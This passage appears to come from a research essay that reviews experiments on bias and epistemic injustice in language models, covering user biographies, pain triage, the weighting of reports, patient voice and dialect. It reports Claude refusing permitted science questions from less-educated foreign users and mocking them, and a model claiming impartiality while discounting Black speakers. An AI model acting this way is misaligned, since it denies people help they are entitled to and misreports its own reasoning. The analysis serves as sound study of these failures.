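| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's score on SciQ fell by about four points for the less-educated American and less than one for the educated Iranian, but by 26 for the user who was both less educated and Iranian. GPT-4's score hardly changed. Llama's score fell with all four biographies, including the educated American's, but not when the biographies came from real doctoral students, so something in the wording of the four may have lowered its scores.

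The 69.3% figure comes from a single biography. With another set of less-educated users, Claude scored about 80% for an Iranian man and an Iranian woman, and 83 to 85% for Chinese users. GPT-4's score also fell with this set, from 96.2% to between 93.1% and 94.1%, for Americans as well as foreigners. Claude's scores therefore fell consistently, but how far they fell depended heavily on the biography.

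Claude also refused almost 11% of the questions from less-educated non-native speakers, against 3.6% with no biography. Refusals count as failures in the accuracy figures. The researchers read the refusals and judged 43.74% of Claude's replies to less-educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% for educated users and for the other two models. In a 2024 version of the paper, Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote a reply in which Claude declined because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude refused to discuss topics including nuclear power, reproductive anatomy and the 9/11 attacks with less-educated users from Iran or Russia.

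Some of the mocking replies read like lines written for a character rather than replies to a user. One contains the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English", and others are in an invented rustic dialect. Claude may have taken the first-person biography as a character to play, and a character with little schooling would get science questions wrong. If so, some of the errors would come from role-play rather than a low opinion of the person asking. They would harm a real user just as much, but a developer would need a different fix.

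### Worse service and disbelief

The results for Claude meet most of the four-part test for testimonial injustice. Its answers were less accurate, the biography caused the drop, and a user's schooling cannot justify a wrong answer to a science question. Harm is only implied, because there was no real user.

These imaginary users asked questions and got worse service, but they had not reported anything that the assistant needed to believe. Fricker's theory is mainly about disbelief, which means giving too little weight to what a speaker reports. An assistant can believe Delia, the hospital cleaner, and still help her badly, or help her well while doubting her. Claude's remark about the small village does suggest a low estimate of the user as a knower, but it concerns what she could understand, not whether to believe her.

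Most experiments measure the quality of service users receive, because researchers can check a model's answers to exam questions. It is much harder to measure how far a model treated what users said as true.

Newer models have done better on some tests of the service they give. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in November 2026, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model played a doctor, rated a patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The cases were identical except for the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or indicated only by a name. American doctors undertreat the pain of Black patients, so a model trained on medical text might do the same.

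Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient, and no difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. Six differences remained significant after a milder correction within single models, and all six favoured Black patients. The opioid results were less precise. In a smaller study of four models, Young and Matthews could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. One model gave the white man the higher opioid dose in 6% of its responses, while another gave the same man that dose in 93%.

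These results don't show that newer models would pass the biography test. Developers have most reason to watch race and sex, and Claude's big losses came from a combination of little schooling and foreign origin, which the pain study did not vary.

### Guessing the author and marking the work

In *Veracity Bias and Beyond*, Zhou and Di Eugenio (2025) showed five models from 2023 and 2024 a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, and told them to match the answers to students identified only by race (White, Black or Asian). Gemini 1.5 Pro assigned wrong answers to the Black student more often than right ones, by 28 percentage points in maths and 42 in coding. Across maths, coding and common-sense questions, this gap was largest for the Black student in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o was an exception in coding, where it tended to attribute wrong answers to the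 White student. It also refused 28% of the coding questions when the options named races, but no model refused when typical first names indicated race instead.

This shows that the models had learned a stereotype, in Fricker's neutral sense, but not that they discounted what students said, because no student had told them anything.

In their other experiment, which comes closer to passing the test, Zhou and Di Eugenio asked four of the models to mark the same work under different names and ethnicities. In one example, a model gave Emily the mark for solving 19 − 3 = 2 + r but gave Ebony zero for identical working, even though its explanation of Ebony's supposed mistake reached the same answer, 14. This example would pass the whole test if Ebony were a real pupil.

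The average differences between groups are much less clear. GPT-4o changed its mark on 17% of maths problems when the student's ethnicity changed, but also on 9% when only a meaningless placeholder changed. It marked Black students above White ones on 8% of problems, while Gemini marked White students above Black ones on 3%, and neither gap was statistically significant. The only consistent pattern was in essays, where all four models tended to give Asian authors the lowest scores. A model can therefore show a strong stereotype about who makes mistakes and still mark actual work fairly evenly, so an experiment that only asks models to guess will overstate how unfairly they treat people.

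### Setting a report aside

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested disbelief directly with a game involving two urns, one holding mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model has to judge which urn the chips are coming from. Another participant, briefly described in the prompt, draws a chip and announces its colour. These reports are true 80% of the time, but the researchers withhold that figure and ask the model to estimate the participant's reliability, $q$.

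If the red urn contains a share $p$ of red chips and the blue urn the same share of blue ones, a report of "red" multiplies the odds on the red urn by

$$\frac{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}{(1-p)q + p(1-q)}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.8$, the ratio is 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6, which raises a probability of 50% to 62%. With $q = 0.5$, the ratio is exactly 1, so the report doesn't change the probability.

Models often answered exactly 0.5 and almost never gave a figure between 0.5 and 0.6. Arnold and colleagues conclude that 0.5 was not just the far end of mild distrust. The model was deciding not to assess the speaker at all. How often this happened depended on the model and the description:

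| Model and reasoning effort | Set aside, Black speaker | Set aside, white speaker | Average $q$ otherwise, Black speaker | Average $q$ otherwise, white speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
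| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

At high effort, Luna set aside 46% of reports from Black speakers and 9% of those from white speakers by answering 0.5. Among the reports it did assess, its estimates were slightly higher for Black speakers. Excluding the 0.5 answers as non-responses would therefore make Luna appear to favour Black speakers. With those answers included, its average estimate was 0.69 for Black speakers and 0.78 for white speakers.

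Luna's explanations sound scrupulously fair. In one session it wrote that the speaker's race, gender and job had no effect on its estimate, and then gave a Black professor 0.5. Arnold and colleagues think that training against the use of race has taught the model to drop a person's evidence along with their race. The habit depends on particular words. "Black" often appeared in Luna's reasons for setting a report aside, but *negro* never did when the game was in Spanish.

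The result doesn't generalise across models. Terra set aside white speakers more often, Opus never set anyone aside, and the differences for Sonnet were not statistically significant. But for Luna, this is the best evidence so far of a model disbelieving people because of a stated identity. Luna gave the report less weight when only the speaker's description had changed, and race has no bearing on who tells the truth about a chip. Nobody was harmed, since it was a game, and the speaker was a third party rather than the user.

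The discount does not by itself show that Luna was prejudiced. Arnold and colleagues attribute it to a correction for prejudice, and Luna's estimates show no contempt for Black speakers. They also ran a twelve-round version in which they told the model after each round whether the report had been true and gave it a score for its estimate. By the last rounds, the trust that four of the five configurations gave Black and white speakers with identical records differed by no more than 0.02. If prejudice is a disposition that resists evidence, this result counts against calling the discount prejudice. But such feedback doesn't help someone who speaks once and whose word nobody checks, which is the usual situation of a person typing to an assistant.

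The obvious instructions backfired. When Arnold and colleagues warned Luna, at low effort, that reports were not always accurate, it set aside 72% of reports from Black speakers and 37% from white speakers. Telling it to treat the speaker's description as irrelevant led it to set aside at least 63% of reports from every group, including speakers with no description.

Young and Matthews found a more encouraging sign by accident. In a pilot, their cases included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two of the four models repeated the patient's number every time, and the others did so in 83% and 61% of responses, with no significant difference by race or sex. Young and Matthews then removed the ratings, because a model that copies a number can't reveal a bias. The copying is still evidence that these models took patients at their word about their pain, regardless of race or sex,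 but it is weak evidence because a model can copy a figure without judging the patient.

### Experts, friends and forecasters

A user can also be disadvantaged when a model gives too much weight to someone else's answer. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions along with a note that, for example, nine domain experts had all answered no. The note was right half the time, at random. With no note, the models got 10 to 12% of the reading-comprehension questions wrong. When the note attributed a wrong answer to nine experts, the models gave that answer 36.5% of the time. When it attributed the wrong answer to nine other language models, the figure was 16.0%. Nine friends had about the same influence as nine language models, so their answers changed the error rate only slightly.

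Bajaj and Tiganj also compared the influence of one human with that of one language model. On the reading questions, when a model changed its original answer, it moved towards a human expert's answer 91% of the time but towards a friend's only 40% of the time. A person without credentials usually had less influence than the language model.

These results don't prove that the models defer too much, because nine real experts who agree are strong evidence and the models couldn't have known that the labels were arbitrary. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) tried to measure the harm done by deference. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and contract law, each with an excerpt that was meant to settle it. After the model answered, another assistant contradicted it without giving reasons. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when the prompt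 described this assistant as a specialist and 10.0% when it did not.

Changing an answer is good if the answer was wrong. If a share $a$ of the first answers is right, and the model then changes a share $h$ of its right answers and $b$ of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,b - a\,h$$

In a version where the specialist gave an argument, GPT-4o-mini started with 91.8% of its answers right. It then corrected 70.0% of its mistakes, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points, but abandoned 27.7% of its correct answers, which lowered it by 25.4, for a net loss of 19.7 points. A model that starts at 90% accuracy improves by revising its answers only if it corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

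All five main models lost accuracy after the specialist disagreed, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. These losses probably exaggerate the danger, because the specialist contradicts every answer. When a model is right 90% of the time, the specialist is right only 10% of the time, far less often than any real expert. The effect of the label is more informative. When both sources gave the same argument, calling one a specialist raised the rate at which three models changed their answers by 4.4 to 5.6 points. For four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was 2.0 points.

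These experiments don't meet the test for testimonial injustice, because expertise does bear on reliability and the sources belonged to no social group. They are indirectly relevant to users, because if a title adds weight to an argument already on the page, people without one are at a disadvantage even when they know as much. Anderson's worry about unequal access to the markers of credibility applies here.

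A speaker's track record is a better guide to reliability than a title. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, invented a village where one man had forecast the river level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. All six models in the study trusted the better forecaster more on new river forecasts, by 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100. Trusting the weaker forecaster less was warranted. Five of the six models also trusted the better forecaster more when he explained local events by natural causes, such as a fever that came from the goat pens, but hardly more when he blamed the spirits of the burial ground.

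That is reasonable enough, since skill at forecasting river levels is little evidence of knowledge about spirits. But if the forecaster said that a river spirit told him the levels, the models also trusted his natural explanations less, although his record was just as good. This is defensible, because a man who credits a spirit for his forecasts has given some reason to doubt his grasp of causes. The defence would be much weaker if he were reporting what he had seen, such as which day the fever started. Guan did not test such reports, which are what religious users would most need an assistant to believe.

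### The same argument under another name

Guan also found that models rate a statement as more credible when its wording fits the speaker's role. People rate an obscure New Age sentence as more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader. Most of the models rated it as more credible from the spiritual leader, but favored the physicist when Guan rewrote the sentence in equally empty physics vocabulary.

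A speaker's stated nationality can also change how AI systems respond to political opinions. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale (2025) in which four AI systems agreed less with policy statements when they were attributed to "a person from China". In one case, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%. The model's stated reason was that a Chinese individual would be expected to side with the Chinese government. Germani and Spitale call the overall pattern anti-Chinese bias. Loi thinks the explanation is narrower and that the model was reacting to a mismatch between the speaker and the opinion.

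If Loi is right, the injustice could be worse for some speakers. A Chinese woman says she supports Taiwan's independence, and the model replaces her view with her government's because of her nationality. It applies the stereotype despite direct evidence against it. However, one example cannot show how often this happens, and a model can agree with her less without doubting that she means what she says.

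Loi followed this up with a preregistered study, meaning that he fixed the plan publicly in advance. It collected 2,976 ratings of how strong short political arguments were, under different names. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security 0.359 out of 1 when it came from CODEPINK, an American anti-war group, and 0.639 when it came from College Republicans. For an argument about civil rights, the scores were 0.742 and 0.721. If Sol simply disliked CODEPINK, the gap would be about the same for both texts. Instead the two gaps differ by

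$$(0.359 - 0.639) - (0.742 - 0.721) \approx -0.30$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed gaps that depended on the text, while GPT-4o's were small.

Loi accepts that models should consider who is making a claim when nobody can check it, and that a politician who speaks against his own side may deserve extra credit. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4 gave speaking against one's own side as its reason for raising the score of an argument from a German politician known for fiscal discipline. In another conversation, it lowered a score because the position seemed inconsistent with the speaker's party. Loi objects that the model applies no stated rule and lets doubts about whether the speaker would make an argument affect its rating of the argument's quality.

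This distinction seems right, and it shows which parts of the test the results meet. An argument's strength doesn't depend on which organisation signs it, so a lower rating for the same text is unwarranted. The cause is less certain, because CODEPINK and College Republicans differ in fame and expertise as well as politics. The study also had no unsigned version for comparison, so it can't show whether Sol lowered one group's score or raised the other's. A lower score doesn't harm an organisation until someone relies on it.

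### What a stated identity can miss

All of these experiments depend on how they signal the speaker's identity to the model. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of signal matters. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, asking for advice on health, salaries and the law. They signalled that a user was Black or white with a first name, an explicit label, earlier conversations or, for Black users, dialect, and measured how each signal shifted the answers.

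For a given signal, the shifts for Black and white users were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.98. Between different signals for the same group, the correlation was only about 0.66. So how race was signalled made more difference than which race it was. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 looked more favourable to Black users with some signals and less favourable with others. A company that tests only names and finds no gap has therefore shown little about how its model responds to other signals of race.

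In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Switching between rating applicants and ranking them had effects about as large as the demographic ones.

Answers can also change by chance. When Young and Matthews sent one small model the same prompt twice with a different random seed, its pain rating changed in 35% of cases. A study that reports how often answers change with the patient's race means little unless it also reports how often they change when the prompt stays the same. The biography experiment partly deals with this by using nearly 2,000 questions and repeating them four times.

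The study's more serious weakness is caricature. GPT-4 wrote many of the biographies when asked for someone "very uneducated" who, in some cases, also "speaks poor English". Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that language models exaggerate when they imitate people. They found no systematic difference between the invented biographies and those adapted from real people, but all the real people were doctoral students, so the comparison provides little evidence about the less-educated users who fared worst.

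They defend the method by noting that memory features can put personal details before a question, much as a biography does. That is a fair defence, and it gives companies good reason to repeat the test on every new model, using the notes their own products store. But stating an identity can also make a model more cautious, as "Black" seems to have done with Luna, and a model that handles the label carefully may still be careless with subtler signs. Few people describe their schooling before asking about their tablets, so any impression the model forms of it usually comes from how they write.

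## Experiments that change how the speaker talks

Delia, the hospital cleaner, never tells the assistant how long she spent at school, but her spelling may suggest it. Several research groups have run experiments that vary only the voice, spelling, dialect or language of a message, without stating the speaker's identity.

A worse answer in such an experiment can have several causes, and a lower test score doesn't distinguish between them. The model may misread unfamiliar prose, as it might misread a badly drafted contract, which is only a loss of accuracy. It may understand the message but judge the writer less favorably, which could lead to testimonial injustice. Or it may lack the words and concepts that the speaker relies on, which is a hermeneutical problem.

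### One illness in three voices

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) uses 1,000 cases from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. A Gemini model retold each case in three voices. The clinical voice is a doctor's third-person summary. In the socioeconomic voice, patients tell their own story along with their worries about money and work. In the cultural voice, they tell it through family duty, tradition and bodily metaphor. An automated check confirmed that each version kept every fact in the original, and three physicians who read 300 of the retellings found nothing missing or altered.

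Twelve open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, then answered the multiple-choice questions. On average they got 63.5% right in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. Every model did worse in the socioeconomic and cultural voices than in the clinical one, and wrong answers rose by about a quarter. The larger models were more accurate overall, but the gap between the clinical voice and the other two was no smaller for them. These results are weak evidence about the most popular assistants, which run on much more capable models.

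One case concerns a 53-year-old shopkeeper who has become rude to customers, muddles his accounts and cannot find words. The right answer is Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia. In the clinical version, he denies hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease. In the cultural voice, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," and 8 of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, a disease marked by visual hallucinations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models read the metaphor as a symptom.

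The socioeconomic version of the same case makes it doubtful that the metaphor is the whole cause. In that version the man says "I ain't seeing things", which mentions no phantoms or spirits, and again 8 of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia. The generator had also pasted the original exam text at the end, and that text states plainly that he had no hallucinations.

The versions also differ in who vouches for the facts, so the results don't necessarily show that the models disbelieved the patient. In the clinical voice, a doctor seems to have recorded the denial, the blood pressure and the test score, while in the others the patient reports them from memory. A hearer might reasonably trust the doctor's record of a test score a little more. That would justify less confidence in the answer, but it would seldom change which of the four diagnoses is best.

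### What else changed with the voice

The patients' versions average 261 and 301 words, against 117 for the clinical one. Most add some medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy, and only about half give the patient's age as a number. Singh and colleagues tested whether these differences explain the gap:

- Length made no difference. The gap was 9.4 points for the shorter half of the retellings and 9.8 for the longer half.
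- The gap did not grow with the amount of added medical detail, whichever of three AI judges counted it.
- Missing ages explained a little. Where both patients' versions gave the age as a number, the gap was 8.5 points. It was 6.5 points in the 106 cases where each version also added at most one relevant detail.
- Missing facts cannot explain all of it. In 84 cases the socioeconomic version contained the whole original text, and models still did 6.8 points worse on it than on the clinical version.

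The versions also differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues generated the clinical versions at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model's wording more predictable, and the patients' versions at a high one. Only the patients' versions are in the first person. For these reasons, they do not claim that voice alone caused the gap. A plain first-person retelling of the same length, generated at the same temperature, would have helped to show how much of the gap came from the patients being poor or traditional and how much from their stories being long and wandering.

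The voices are also a language model's idea of how people talk. In the cultural version, the shopkeeper says that the names of things "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket", which few shopkeepers anywhere would say. The physicians rated the cultural retellings 4.19 out of 5 for realism, but they agreed poorly with one another, and nobody from a community that the voices might represent checked the retellings.

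The safest description of the result is therefore a loss of accuracy when patients tell their own stories. That loss could still be unjust on Anderson's structural account. The metaphors came from Gemini. If they had been metaphors that a real community uses for illness, the models' failures on them would be evidence of a hermeneutical problem.

### Rewriting the patient's account

Singh and colleagues then tried several ways to close the gap. One medical model could not produce usable rewrites, so the figures below cover the other 11. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers, averaged across the two patients' voices.

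| Method | Clinical voice | Patients' voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
| Ignore the patient's voice | 63.2 | 54.7 | 8.5 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6 | 58.6 | 9.0 |
| Fill in a form, then answer from it | 56.4 | 51.5 | 4.9 |
| Answer from the story and the form | 62.6 | 56.1 | 6.5 |
| Rewrite as a clinical vignette, then answer from it | 63.3 | 58.6 | 4.7 |

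Telling the models to ignore the patient's language, health literacy and cultural framing removed 14% of the gap, but only because their answers to the clinical voice got worse. A form with fields for details such as symptoms and medications halved the gap by making everyone's answers worse. A company that reported only the gap could present either result as progress.

The best remedy was to have the same model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical vignette and then answer from the rewrite alone. This halved the gap and raised accuracy on accounts in patients' voices by 3.9 points. So the models already had much of the medical knowledge they needed, and could apply more of it when the account was written the way a doctor would write it.

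That doesn't settle whether they had misread the patients or thought less of them, since an employer prejudiced against an accent would also judge more fairly from a typed transcript. The gap that remained after rewriting is more informative, and it points to misreading. The rewrites kept 96% of the facts from the clinical versions but only 84% and 81% from the patients' versions. In a sample that Singh and colleagues audited, the remaining gap disappeared once they accounted for these lost facts.

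Rewriting also introduced errors. About a third of the rewrites of patients' stories gave a numeric age that the patient had not stated, typically wrong by about eight years. Of the rewrites from the socioeconomic voice, 29% contained a vital sign, test result or dose that the patient had never mentioned. By a rough calculation from the published averages, rewriting corrected about 15 in every 100 answers for the patients' voices and made about 11 correct answers wrong.

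For a patient who wants the right diagnosis, this partly fixes the problem. But the rewrite instructions require the model to drop money worries, family pressure, emotion and metaphor. The shopkeeper had explained that he avoided doctors because his share of the fee "wipes out my whole week's profit". That doesn't help diagnose his illness, but it matters a great deal to what he should do next. An assistant that answers from the rewrite might recommend a scan he will never book. In Fricker's terms, the rewrite reduces him from an informant about his whole situation to a source of symptoms.

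Whether the remedy repeats the injustice depends largely on what happens to the patient's original account. Doctors routinely translate patients' stories into notes, and a rewrite used as a working note is no worse than that. If the rewrite replaces the patient's account in the record, every later reader sees the story only in the clinic's concepts, which looks much more like contributory injustice. Singh and colleagues say that rewrites must not replace the patient's words in a clinical record, and that clinicians should still be able to see the original.

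However, keeping the patient's original story may widen the gap. When the models answered from the story and the form together, the gap was 6.5 points, larger than with the form alone, although their answers were more accurate. Singh and colleagues did not test the story together with a prose rewrite, the combination most likely to give an accurate answer without losing what the patient wanted to say.

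### Typos, capitals and colourful language

An assistant doing triage decides whether someone can manage at home, should see a clinician, or needs a test or referral. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed patients' messages in nine ways meant to preserve the medical facts, then asked GPT-4 and three other models for advice. Two of the changes swapped or removed the patient's gender, and the others altered style or typing.

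The table shows how five of the changes affected the models' advice on whether to manage at home. Models sometimes change their advice when they answer the same message twice, so the figures are percentage points above that background rate.

| Change to the message | Any change in advice | Change towards staying at home | Wrong advice to stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful, emotional language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
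| Hesitant, anxious language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Typos did less damage than extra spaces or lower-case letters, though they should have done the most of any typing change if the models had learned to distrust people who spell badly. Lower case also doesn't mark a particular group, since people of every background type that way. Gourabathina and colleagues read the results as general brittleness rather than as a reliable effect of any particular change. Their measure also counts only changes toward less care. Overall accuracy on these messages did not fall, so improvements elsewhere must have offset the wrong advice to stay at home.

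The effect of colourful language comes closer to testimonial injustice, because hearers have often taken emotion as a sign that a patient is exaggerating. The effect of hesitant language is harder to judge, because someone who writes that a pain "might" be getting worse has given slightly weaker evidence than someone who writes that it is.

After some of the changes, models also made more errors for women than for men, by about 7% when the change was extra spaces. When Gourabathina and colleagues removed all mention of gender and had the models guess it, similar gaps appeared between patients guessed to be women and those guessed to be men. We would expect such gaps if models discounted what patients say because of how they write. But the models may also guess gender from the complaint itself, in which case the two groups could differ medically.

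A follow-up with doctors makes disbelief a less likely explanation for the effects of style. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 7,000 judgments from ten physicians with the answers of five models. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original messages, close to the doctors' 90.5%, but lost 10.1 points when the language became colourful. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and altering the messages increased this tendency. An assistant that sends someone to a clinic unnecessarily has not given her too little credence and, if anything, has taken her complaint too seriously.

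Because their rewording might have accidentally changed the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where most doctors gave the same recommendation before and after the change. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, and the Chinese model Qwen2.5 lost 13.0. This shows that the models changed their advice where most doctors saw no reason to. It can't show that doctors are steadier than models in general, because the cases were chosen for the doctors' consistency, although *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) had reported the same contrast.

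### Judging people by their dialect

The best-known experiment on dialect is already old by the standards of the field. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a 1960s method in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, along with unmatched tweets in both dialects. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

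The model reads one version and then continues a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be". Researchers compare the probability it gives to a word $w$ after each version:

$$q(w) = \log p(w \mid \text{dialect version}) - \log p(w \mid \text{standard version})$$

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after the dialect version and 0.2% after the standard one, $q$ is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. A score above zero means that the dialect made the word more likely. (The probabilities are invented.)

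Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, of which GPT-4 was the newest. The words the models linked most strongly to African American English included "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". When the prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, GPT-4's top words were all positive, such as "intelligent" and "brilliant". In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

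Poor comprehension does not explain these results well, because larger models understood the dialect better yet penalized it more. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether the models were biased against dialects in general, or against any departure from standard English, and found that neither adequately explained the pattern.

This is strong evidence of something like identity prejudice in those models, but less direct evidence of testimonial injustice. The imaginary trials resemble Tom Robinson's, but Robinson testified about what had happened. These defendants' texts were tweets unrelated to any crime, so there was no testimony to disbelieve. A direct test would write a report that the researchers know to be true, such as a description of a theft, in both dialects and ask the models how likely each version is to be true.

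More recent models still judge people by dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts in both dialects. On average, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to call the African American English version professional and 69 points less likely to call its author educated. Sixteen of the models also rated the author as less intelligent, with an average gap of 18 points across all 19. A model that calls a text unprofessional may only be reporting what most employers would think of it, but grammar is not evidence of intelligence.

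The models were also 31 points less likely to call the author hireable. When Törnberg signalled race with a first name instead, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. Törnberg suspects developers have trained away the bias that auditors most often look for, and overcorrected.

Naming the dialect does not have the same protective effect. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias grew when the models saw both dialect versions of a tweet together, and grew again when the prompt named the dialects. Perhaps safety training covers the names of races better than the names of dialects. Training a small model to give both versions the same score reduced bias on some traits when it rated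 one tweet at a time, but not reliably when it compared two. A personnel officer would be asking for this kind of comparison if she gave an assistant two employees' complaints and asked which was more serious.

African American English differs from standard American English in both its prestige and the race people associate with it, so comparing the two can't show which difference the models respond to. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, added to the comparison Nigerian Standard English, which educated Nigerians use in formal settings, and Nigerian Pidgin, which many people dismiss as broken English. Ten open models chose words to describe the speaker as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. All ten linked Pidgin and African American English to more negative words than standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. Nigerian Standard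 English did better than standard American English for tenants, but worse as the relationship became more personal.

Prestige seems to have an effect separate from origin, which fits Anderson's point about markers of credibility. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

### From judgments to replies

In those experiments, models judged speakers rather than helping them. Abdullah and Orji cite a 2024 experiment by Fleisig and colleagues that examined models' replies to speakers. Native speakers of ten varieties of English wrote to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and native speakers rated the replies. The raters found replies to the less prestigious varieties more condescending and stereotyped. GPT-4's replies showed better comprehension of the varieties than GPT-3.5's but more stereotyping, so here too comprehension did not ensure respect.

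Dialect doesn't always bring worse service, however. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two small open models almost never refused requests in African American English or Singapore English, but refused more often when a user stated that he was Black. The answers to dialect requests were also slightly closer to a reference text, though less guarded on topics such as religion and politics.

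Most of these experiments use invented or translated sentences, but Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used real writing in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They added the same new question to the end of 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people had held with chatbots. Two open models then answered questions about symptoms, legal rights, benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. The questions gave every relevant detail, so the user's identity should not have changed the answer.

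In some subjects, the answers for Black and white users, or for women and men, showed statistically significant differences on more than half the questions. But each comparison used thousands of conversations, so even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The largest average gap in recommended salary was a little over $400.

The direction of the differences also varied. Both models were more likely to tell most groups of non-white users to seek medical help, and less likely to tell older users to do so. They were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for government benefits, even though gender doesn't affect eligibility. The benefits result comes closest of these to passing the four-part test, because nothing about the user's reliability could justify it and the loss would be financial.

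Even so, the cause may not be how these people write. Some may have said who they were, and many had been asked to discuss their values or something controversial, so the conversations differed in content as well as style. Kearney and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two.

### Languages with little text online

All the evidence so far concerns English. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared how widely people speak each of 7,613 living languages with how much of it exists online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but a tiny presence on the sites that supply training text, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a far larger presence for its size. Khanna and Li call languages like Javanese "invisible giants" and put 27% of all languages in this group. The label is broad enough to include many languages with far fewer than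 a million speakers, because a language qualifies if its vitality, a score based on speakers and how securely they pass it on, is above the median.

Khanna and Li argue that this imbalance produces both of Fricker's injustices. Their example of testimonial injustice is a system that processes a message in Swahili less well than the same message in English, and so in effect treats the speaker as less reliable. But a model trained on little Swahili may process it poorly no matter who is writing, and that loss of accuracy need not involve prejudice. It may well still be unjust, since Khanna and Li trace the shortage of text partly to colonial rule and to decisions about where to build digital infrastructure.

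Khanna and Li illustrate hermeneutical injustice by imagining training text in isiZulu that has no words for dinosaurs or evolution. A model trained on it could not discuss those subjects well in isiZulu. That would seriously disadvantage a pupil in Durban, but the missing words are school science terms, so the problem is closer to an unfair distribution of knowledge, as with the airstrike death tolls. A better example would be a kind of illness or family obligation that isiZulu speakers describe easily but a model cannot follow. Khanna and Li give evidence about how much text exists in these languages, but not about how well assistants answer in them.

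Having plenty of text in the right language does not guarantee fair treatment either. In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) tested 38 programs that label Bengali text as positive or negative. These are simple classifiers, not assistants. Word choice can reveal a Bengali writer's religion or nationality, because Hindus and Muslims, and people in India and Bangladesh, often use different words for the same thing. In sentences with similar content, 61% of the programs gave more positive scores to Muslim identities and 24% to Hindu ones. Half favoured Bangladeshi identities and 26% favoured Indian ones.

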